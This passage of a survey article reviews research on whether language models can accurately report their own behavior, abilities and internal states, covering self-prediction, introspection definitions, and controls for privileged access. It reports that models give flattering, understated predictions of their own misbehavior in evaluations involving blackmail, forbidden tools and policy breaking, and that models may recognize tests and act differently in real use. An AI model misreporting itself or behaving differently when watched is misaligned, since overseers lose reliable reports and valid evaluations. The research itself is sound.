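# What Language Models Know About Their Own Behavior and Abilities

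## What self-knowledge means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chat assistants built on these models readily answer questions about themselves, and since about 2022 researchers have been checking those answers against what the models do. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behavior, dispositions, abilities or outputs. In the modest sense that most of this research needs, a model has self-knowledge to the extent that its self-reports are correct. This definition does not require the model to be conscious. It also does not specify how the model arrives at a correct answer, which is the subject of most of the disagreement in the field.

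"The model" here means one particular set of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts. Further training can change a model's behavior, so a self-report that was once accurate may become outdated.

### Four questions to one model

Someone could ask an assistant whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, what its next word would be after a given prompt, whether it can solve a particular programming task, or whether it wrote a particular paragraph. These questions concern different facts, and researchers check the answers in different ways, so the term "self-awareness" is too broad to distinguish them.

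The pushback question is about a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, so a single conversation cannot answer it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured this disposition with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. For each subject, the study measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after an objection. A good self-report would have to match these rates. When Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was given only a description of the situation, it estimated its own rate at 0% for every subject, although its measured rates differed from subject to subject.

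The next-word question concerns a single answer, which can be checked by running the prompt separately. Researchers call the model's forecast of that answer a self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of their continuation would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a property of the reply because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the prompt. Models do sometimes make this mistake. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) imagine a user called Annie who asks how the model would respond to "Hi, my name is Eliza", and a model that replies by asking Annie whether she wants to change her name.

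Sampling complicates self-prediction because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the model predicted the second letter of its answer perfectly, it would give "a" a probability of 70%.

Abilities are harder for a model to predict than behavior, because success depends on facts outside the model. A model could foresee every character of the program it is about to write and still be wrong about whether the program works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before any attempt, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already noticed, in *Language Models (Mostly)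 Know What They Know*, that such forecasts are ambiguous, because a model may be estimating how hard a question is for anyone, which requires no self-knowledge.

The authorship question is about where a text came from. A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, and Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their models had no way to tell the tokens they had written from tokens that someone else had supplied. When a model is given a paragraph from an earlier conversation, it can judge the paragraph's origin only from the text itself, for example by whether the wording resembles what it would have produced.

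A model's good score on one kind of question about itself is weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that even among tasks about a model's own outputs, success on one did not reliably predict success on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the models tested at predicting a specified word of its upcoming reply (60.4% correct). But it scored 42.2% at identifying which of five phrasings of a question had produced one of its replies, compared with 60.7% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

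### Reports of a momentary internal state

A fifth kind of question, distinct from these four, is about what is happening inside the model right now. Whether an answer is true depends on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the network computes new activations for each input, layer by layer and token by token. Much of the research focuses on the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads, modifies and passes on.

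Researchers can change activations as well as record them. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains the common method, they average the activations over two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a fixed direction that stands for the difference between the groups. Adding it to the model's internal state during processing pushes the output toward the concept:

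h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength of the steering. The weights do not change.

A model's report about a momentary internal state has to be checked against its activations, because rerunning the prompt and reading the output cannot show whether the report is true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection, which plants known concepts in a model's activations, and asked Anthropic's Claude models whether they noticed anything. Lindsey requires such a report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would have been different had the state been different. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but may well be ungrounded, since training could have taught it the phrase. The state must also influence the report inside the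 network, not through text the model has already written. Lindsey adds a fourth requirement, that the model internally represent that it is in the state before putting it into words, but concedes that the experiments support this only indirectly.

In the strict sense, introspection is a self-report that is accurate because the state or process it describes caused it. Binder and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. This definition rules out certain sources of the answer but does not specify how the model arrives at it. Naphade and colleagues distinguish "policy introspection", which needs only facts about what the model would output, from "mechanistic introspection", which can also involve its parameters and activations. Their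 benchmark tests only policy introspection. Papers that disagree about whether models introspect may therefore be using different definitions.

### Where a correct answer can come from

If the model correctly answers the pushback question by predicting that it would give way about a third of the time, it could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

A language model's statements about itself may come from text about AI systems in its training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, often trillions of tokens. That text includes a lot about chatbots, such as the complaint that they give in to users. A model that repeats this about itself is correct, but it would be equally correct about most of its competitors. Other facts learned in training are true of only one model. Binder and colleagues give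 the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which GPT-4o most likely learned from its training data or found in its prompt. An answer can therefore be specific to a model even if the model hasn't examined itself.

A model's answer about itself may also rest on a record in the prompt. An experimenter can show the model its own measured rates on other subjects, or the conversation may already contain times when it gave in. The model has to infer its behavior from such a record, but anyone else can make the same inference. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, a different model given the same record predicted the behavior somewhat better than the model that had produced it.

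Another source is a tendency stored in the weights. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and researchers also use it to instill a narrow habit on purpose. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers. Because the adapter is separate, researchers can attach or remove it to compare the same model with and without the habit.

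Fine-tuning can affect what a model reports about itself as well as what it does. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues, whose models learned to write insecure code purely from examples. When asked about themselves, these models could state "The code I write is insecure", although no one had trained them on descriptions of the habit. The examples were not in the prompt either, so whatever supported the answer was in the weights.

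Finally, the model may work out the answer during the current response. Binder and colleagues hypothesize that it does this through "self-simulation". In the mountain example, some layers would compute "Fuji" as they would if the model were really continuing the sentence, and later layers would extract the "u". This fits their finding that models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long reply, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, because a whole review is too long to simulate before the first token of the answer.

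The boundary between these last two sources is blurry, since every response involves both weights and computation, but they should lead to different patterns of answers. A stored tendency can support a general description ("I take risks") that stays the same from prompt to prompt, while self-simulation would give an answer that depends on the details of each prompt, including odd ones.

Checking that a model's statement about itself is correct does not show where the statement came from. Another example from Binder and colleagues is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If training included many corrections of the model's multiplication, an outsider with the training data could draw the same conclusion. If it did not, the statement might reflect something only the model can use, which would be a case of privileged access. Testing for privileged access requires comparing the model with an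 outside predictor that has the same data.

### Calibration and discrimination

Self-reports given as probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

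Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 50 of them, and consider two forecasters.

| Forecast for the 50 tasks it solves | Forecast for the 50 tasks it fails | Average forecast | True success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 50% | 1 |

The forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user choose which tasks to hand over. The one that answers 95% or 90% ranks every success above every failure, but it is so overconfident that a user who trusted its numbers would assign all 100 tasks and see half of them fail. Overconfidence is easier to fix, because a user with some past results could learn to assign only the tasks rated 95%, all of which succeed, while no adjustment can produce a ranking from a constant 50%.

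Real models are overconfident like the forecaster, but their discrimination is much weaker. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1, overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked tasks better than chance. The same distinction applies to dispositions. A model might correctly report that it caves more often on moral questions than on algebra and still greatly underestimate both rates, so Blandfort and Pawar score the ordering and the size of the error separately.

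### Why accurate self-reports would matter

The most obvious use for a model's self-knowledge is auditing. Developers test models before release, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that the tests cover a small fraction of the settings a model will meet, and that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to construct. If models could predict their own behavior in such settings, auditors could ask them instead of running the tests. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their own prediction tasks have no practical application, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's reply can generate the reply and look. Self-prediction is useful only when the real situation is expensive, dangerous or difficult to stage, which also makes the prediction hard to check.

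Delegation needs a different kind of self-knowledge. Someone who hands a long task to an AI agent would like to know beforehand if it will probably fail. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical version, in which a system that recognizes missing patient information passes the case to a doctor. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that could predict its own failures would also be more useful to an attacker.

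No behavior could confirm some of the claims a model makes about itself, such as a claim to be suffering. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give two reasons to discount these claims. Human writing is full of first-person descriptions of experience, which a model can reproduce even if they have no link to its own state. A model can also play both characters that claim to be conscious and characters that deny it. Perez and Long have proposed training models to answer checkable questions about themselves accurately, in the hope that their answers to uncheckable questions would then become more informative. Whether accuracy would carry over is unknown, and van Duijn and colleagues judge that current models are far from answering the checkable questions accurately.

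### From confidence studies to the Situational Awareness Dataset

The research grew out of work on confidence. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, asked models of up to 52 billion parameters how likely their own answers were to be true, and trained them to predict whether they could answer a question at all. The following year Yin and colleagues studied whether models recognize questions they cannot answer, and Berglund and colleagues showed that a model could pass a test after fine-tuning on a description of the test but no examples. Laine and colleagues widened the scope in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). According to Ezra and colleagues, it tests whether models know facts about themselves, recognize text they generated, identify the context of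 their deployment, and follow instructions that can be followed only with self-knowledge. Ezra and colleagues add that no task requires a model to simulate its own execution, though Binder and colleagues found one task, Predict Tokens, similar to their self-prediction questions. After they trained models to predict their own replies, scores rose on Predict Tokens but did not improve consistently on the other tasks.

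## Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge about AI

A model can describe its own behavior accurately without having any information specific to itself. Suppose researchers measure how often two models, A and B, give in to a user's objection in four situations, and then ask A to estimate its own rates.

| Situation | A's measured rate | B's measured rate | A's report about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
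| 1 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 65% |

A's report puts the situations in the right order and misses each of A's rates by only 5 points. To see how well the patterns match, subtract each column's average from its entries. A's rates become −30, −10, 10 and 30, and its report becomes −25, −15, 15 and 25. The Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Here it is

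r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²) = 1800 / √(2000 × 1700) ≈ 0.98

This does not show that A has self-knowledge, because A's report correlates with B's behavior at 1.00. B's rates, after the same subtraction, are also −25, −15, 15 and 25.

A differs from B only in situations 1 and 3, where it gives in 10 points less often. A's report doesn't reflect this difference, since every figure in the report is B's rate minus 5 points. The report's average (40%) is closer to A's average than to B's (45%), but a general habit of understating one's own faults would have the same effect, and Blandfort and Pawar found such a habit in real models. So the 0.98 is no reason to think that A knows anything specific to A, because anyone who knew which situations make assistants give in could have written much the same report.

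A test of self-knowledge therefore has to compare the model with an outsider. Researchers disagree about what information the outsider should have, and one definition of introspection doesn't require an outsider.

### Competing definitions of introspection

The comparison is based on privileged access, an idea from philosophy. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate it with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Under the strict version they propose for language models, a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot.

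Binder and colleagues' definition uses a better-informed outsider, a stronger model (M2) that has the training data of the model being tested (M1). "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not count as introspective, since many models would give the same answer. Giving M2 a frontier model's entire training data is impractical, so in their experiments Binder and colleagues gave it examples of M1's behavior, which they assumed to be roughly as useful. Lindsey considers this definition too weak because it doesn't exclude a model that infers things about itself by reading its own earlier outputs. Lindsey would also call a model's knowledge of what it would do "self-modeling" and keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

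In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This is the least demanding account of introspection, and it does not compare the model with an outside observer. Comșa and Shanahan applied it to two answers from Google's Gemini models. Asked how it had written a poem about elephants, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They reject this answer as an imitation of human writers.

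The second answer concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is. The network gives every possible next token a score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising a model's sampling temperature shifts probability away from the highest-scoring tokens, which makes the text stranger. Users can choose a new temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the value in training, and it cannot read the value directly either. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was plain. At a high setting, it wrote a florid sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". They count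 this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate self-report caused by an internal state is not necessarily introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the reading and asks whether they have a fever. The person's internal state caused their accurate answer, but they learned it from the thermometer. The paper instead proposes that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

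The clause about computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the weights and unlimited computing power could in principle work out anything the model computes. Without the clause, no model whose weights someone else could copy would have privileged access. The clause means a model could qualify if it needed little computation to access information that an outsider could find only through a computationally intensive probe of the network.

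### The sampling-temperature experiments

Song and colleagues then tested whether models can report their temperature at all. The Gemini models from the original case were no longer available, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first study, they asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and then to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. The prompt specified a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 responses per model.

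The models' answers depended mostly on the adjective. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the temperature. If they had any access to their temperature, their answers should have changed as it rose. The subject had a smaller effect, though three of the four answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

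The second study used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. It compared the judgment of the model that wrote each sentence with those of the same model in a separate conversation and a different model. Both of these additional judges were told what kind of sentence the prompt had requested. Accuracy was no better than random guessing, and the model that wrote the sentence did no better than a different model.

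This is good evidence that these four models had no privileged access to their temperature. It is weaker than the thermometer as an argument against the lighter definition, because that definition also requires accuracy and the reports were at chance. Showing that the definition admits too much would require reports that are reliably right and that any outsider could match. Comșa and Shanahan chose Gemini Pro 1.0 because its text varied more with temperature than Gemini 1.5's did, and they said that its judgments were sometimes wrong. They offered the case as a conceptual example and did not measure accuracy.

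The lighter definition of introspection has a better defense than the elephant example. According to some philosophical accounts, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior and speech. If these accounts are right, a strict demand for privileged access would also exclude a good deal of human introspection. Another advantage of the lighter definition is that one can trace every link from the temperature to the style of the sentence, then to the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to be accurate about itself, by contrast, might produce an ability that nobody can connect to any internal state. A reasoning model could also write its test sentence in a monologue hidden from the user.

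Song and colleagues answer the last point by arguing that a third party could also prompt the model for a sentence and judge it, with no more effort. I find it hard to see a reply if the aim is to learn something from a model that one could not learn by watching it, so for that aim, comparing the model with an outsider is the right test.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that introspection requires more than privileged access. A model uses its hidden states when it classifies the sentiment of a review, but no one calls that introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Self-simulation involves privileged access but not second-order computation. The controls described below test only for privileged access.

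### Controls that leave the model as it is

The simplest rival explanation for a correct self-prediction is that the predictor guessed the usual answer. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always answers "even" will be right 80% of the time without reading the prompt. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as successful only if it beats this baseline. Beating it shows only that the predictor uses something in the prompt, which another model may be able to use equally well. When Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would switch answers after "Are you sure?", Llama reached 74.5% against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, reached 76.5%.

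In cross-prediction, researchers train one model, M2, on examples of another model's behavior, then have both models predict what the other model, M1, will do in new cases. If M1 predicts itself better than M2 does, the examples they share cannot alone account for its success. M1 might just be better at this sort of task, so Binder and colleagues ran pairs of models in both directions. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, one model's greater ability cannot explain both results. For one pair, they also checked that more examples no longer improved the accuracy of the model predicting the other. On most of their simpler tasks, the models predicted themselves best. However, cross-prediction does not rule out that M1 does better because M2 is a very different kind of model.

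When a model predicts its own dispositions, the main worry is that it is relying on general knowledge about AI. The most direct check is the generic-subject control, in which researchers ask the same question with the same information, but about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the generic answer predicts the model's behavior equally well, asking about "you" has not improved the prediction. In Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, the generic answer did about equally well. But a tie doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since a model might answer the generic question by drawing on its own tendencies. A model can also be less willing to answer one of the questions frankly. On an evaluation of misuse under pressure, first-person questions about any named model produced constant denial, while the generic version still produced graded answers.

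Model A's behavior can also be predicted by averaging what other models say about themselves, which keeps the first-person wording. If this average fits A's behavior as well as A's own report does, the reports probably express a shared picture of assistants. But averaging cancels out random errors, so the average can predict A's behavior better than A's own report even when that report contains information specific to A. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also scored each model's answers against every model's behavior. Self-knowledge should make a model's answers fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior, but in their data the difference was tiny.

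Another control uses the average measured behavior of the other models, which captures whatever the situations bring about in all of them. Researchers can test whether a self-report adds information beyond this average by using a partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains between report and behavior after both have been adjusted for the average. In the invented example, with B as the only other model, no relationship remains, because A's report is a copy of B's rates shifted by a constant. It would be unfair to require self-reports to predict behavior better than the average does, since the average draws on measurements that the model never saw. A positive partial correlation does not prove self-knowledge. As Blandfort and Pawar note, it could come from a sensible reading of the test questions that the comparison models happen to lack.

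A model can sometimes seem to have access to its own activations when the information it needs is in the prompt. In some experiments, researchers sort texts into categories according to a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before any layer of the network had processed them, and these classifiers matched or beat the models. In a task about conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a false claim in its prompt, the classifier saw just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and scored 0.50, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.46. In a related task, they shuffled the labels used to define the categories, so that the categories no longer followed the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

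All of these comparisons depend on how precisely the behavior has been measured. Suppose the rates in the example came from 20 questions per situation. A rate of 50% would then have a standard error of about 11 points, more than the entire difference between A and B. The noise ceiling takes this into account. Blandfort and Pawar simulate pairs of repeated measurements from the observed rates and sample sizes, calculate how well the two members of a pair correlate (the reliability), and take the square root:

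ceiling = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of only 0.8, so a self-report with a correlation of 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. Cases with a reliability below 0.5 are excluded. Comparing results with the ceiling helps avoid mistaking noisy data for a model's ignorance, but it doesn't show whether a successful prediction came from self-knowledge or from general knowledge about AI.

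### Controls that change the model

A model might have learned a fixed description of itself that happens to be right. Researchers can test this by changing the model's behavior and asking it to predict that behavior again. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. The new examples contained no questions about hypothetical behavior, so a memorized self-description should have stayed the same, but the model's predictions matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior. The evidence is indirect, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the assumption that an outsider could not have predicted the changes from the same 1,000 answers.

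Training a model to describe itself creates the opposite problem, because the training can change the behavior the model is supposed to describe. For example, a model that gives in 30% of the time might learn from its own records to report 30%. If the training also raises its actual rate to 45%, that report is out of date. So researchers have to measure the behavior again after training. Blandfort and Pawar did so and found that their fine-tuned models were partly describing how they had behaved before fine-tuning. For the same reason, Binder and colleagues trained the outsider on M1's behavior after self-prediction training, which if anything favored the outsider.

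Training can also make a model's behavior more uniform, which makes it easier to predict. Binder and colleagues controlled for this by selecting prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers varied by a similar amount, and their results held. Even if a model's report is still accurate when its behavior is measured again, the model may only have learned the figure from records of its behavior, which an outsider could have learned too.

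### How similarity can imitate privileged access

A model resembles a copy of itself more than it resembles any other model, which can produce a self-advantage in an experiment even when self-descriptions have no effect. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) is a clear example. It had models make 110 forced choices and write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to other models and to fresh copies of the model that wrote it. It scored how closely each reader's choices matched those of the description's author, with 1 meaning identical choice probabilities. With DeepSeek-V3's description in the prompt, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.831 and a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.929.

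The copy of DeepSeek-V3 finished ahead of GLM-4.5-Air because it had started ahead, so its higher final score is not evidence that DeepSeek-V3 makes better use of a description of itself. With no description, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.886, while fresh copies of a model typically score about 0.979. Reading the description made both models match the author less closely.

Similarity between models can distort predictions in the same way. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models predict themselves better than similarity alone would explain. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability and separately asked the model which was better English.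 They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and it had no additional advantage with itself once the analysis accounted for similarity. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. The study shows that Binder and colleagues' design could not rule out similarity as the source of the advantage they found. It leaves open whether similarity was the source, because none of the models it tested had been trained to predict themselves.

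Some other positive results have the same gap. Naphade and colleagues found that untrained models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but did not adjust for how similar the models were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those other models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own reasoning trace, although Gemma 3 models, which produce no trace, also showed it. Because the other explainers all came from different families, the comparison did not include a model closely similar to the one being explained.

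How much this matters depends on how introspection is defined. Lindsey accepts that models are best at predicting themselves and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. If model A predicts its behavior by running its own weights, its answer draws on something that an outsider with different weights lacks. On this view, the access works through similarity between the predicting model and the predicted one, though Lindsey does not count it as introspection. A nearly identical model could still predict A almost as well, which is a problem for anyone who wants the prediction to depend on A being the model in question.

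### When a null result means little

If two models behave almost identically, an outsider's accurate description of either one will also fit the other, so self-knowledge adds almost nothing. In the opening example, a flawless report by A of its own behavior would correlate with A's behavior at 1.00 and with B's at 0.98. An experiment with four situations could not realistically detect that difference.

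Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With B as the only other model and no measurement error, A's share is about 0.05. In their data it ranged from about 0.04 for exam performance, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking company policy while acting as an agent. Failure to find self-knowledge is much more telling in the second case. The share is an upper limit, since some stable peculiarities of a model may be things it could never report, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

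Agreement between models can hide a real self-advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. One probe read the model's own activations, and another read a different model's activations on the same question. Across full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that had learned when the other model would succeed was usually right about the first model too.

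They therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This shows that a model's activations contain information about its own success that other models' activations lack, but it does not show that the model can put this information into words. On mathematical questions there was still no advantage, which agreement between the models can no longer explain.

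## Comparing models' self-descriptions with their measured behavior

In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar applied most of these controls together. They compared the self-descriptions of twelve model entries from six labs with the models' behavior in nine evaluations. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested both with and without reasoning.

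Three of the evaluations use MMLU questions. One measures accuracy in each subject, and another is the pushback test described earlier. The third is an exam that shows the points for each option and gives the most points for an option the model believes is wrong. In DiscrimEval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, about people whose age, gender and race are varied. MASK measures how often a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. In the remaining four, the model acts as an agent with tools. PropensityBench pressures it to use a forbidden tool. Two use a simulated airline desk and measure how often the model makes a change that company policy forbids and how often it passes the customer to a human. Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios give the model a chance to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person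 die.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects, and the main score is the correlation across conditions between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar tuned fifteen prediction methods on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the rest. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation where the model's behavior was constant or too noisy to rank, which left 93 of 108.

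### Predictions with and without the self

These are the average correlations on the held-out data for the methods that bear most directly on self-knowledge:

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | Outside model shown the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
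| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

With only a description, the models' answers about themselves had almost no relationship with their behavior. More information helped, but it helped at least as much when the question was about AI agents in general. For the exact items, asking about "you" had at most a small advantage (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). Averaging may explain some of the +0.35, but not the +0.28, which came from a single model answering a question with a different subject.

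None of these predictions is strong. Models' predictions about themselves reached a median of 27% of the noise ceiling when the questions used the exact items, while predicting a model's behavior from the average measured behavior of the other models, without asking any questions, gave a correlation of +0.53. In the agentic evaluations, though, the models saw only the start of a long interaction, so their predictions there may be weak partly because the rest was hard to forecast.

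The item-based answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of +0.02. During tuning, the self-advantage was larger on PropensityBench (+0.21) and exam accuracy (+0.17), but on held-out data it fell to −0.11 and +0.03.

One analysis of the tuning data suggests that a model could show a small self-advantage without describing itself. When a model saw the exact exam questions and predicted a different, named model's accuracy, its answers fit its own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to make the model start processing it, and this affects the prediction no matter which model the prediction is about. The prediction would then draw on information specific to the model, without the model using it as information about itself.

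Item-based self-predictions still had a small partial correlation with behavior (+0.12) after adjustment for the other models' average behavior, which suggests some signal beyond what the models have in common. Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval (+0.15) and the pushback test (+0.21), and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Only the DiscrimEval result had been predicted in advance. A sensible reading of the items could produce both results.

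A more specific test on the tuning data found no sign that models know how they differ from other assistants. If a model did know, the gap between its answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general should correlate with the gap between its behavior and the average. Across four versions of the questions, that correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.05. This counts against reading the leftover signal as self-knowledge, although the test covered only the six smaller models.

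### The flattering shift

Models consistently predicted more flattering rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they worked from the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their predictions for themselves were 7 points higher. People's forecasts of their own conduct are often flattering too.

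The wording of the question may explain this. In a version that changed only the subject of the final question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about a typical assistant. Models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), which may be sincere but still predict their behavior poorly. They answer the question about a typical assistant with an estimate of frequency.

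The shift is not always an error. On the exam with misleading points, the first-person predictions were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic ones were 31 points too high. The generic question came closer to the true average on the other five misbehavior evaluations. Over all the evaluations, however, its typical error was slightly larger than the first-person question's, at 27 points against 25 for predictions from a description and 24 against 23 for predictions from the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the item-based generic question as the best calibrated. It removes most of the understatement on average, but it is little better for predicting the rate in one particular situation.

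### Frontier models

The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'. On the four evaluations comparable across sizes, the correlation between self-reports and measured behavior was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to have better self-reports (r = +0.48, p ≈ 0.12). When given the exact items, frontier models reached a correlation of +0.36 and smaller models +0.32, but the frontier models' predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

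Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in any of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, each sampled 20 times. These evaluations therefore could not show whether the two models' self-descriptions predict differences in their behavior across conditions. The models may also have recognized the scenarios as tests. If so, they could behave differently in real use, and an accurate self-description could look wrong when compared with the test results.

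### Questions about single prompts

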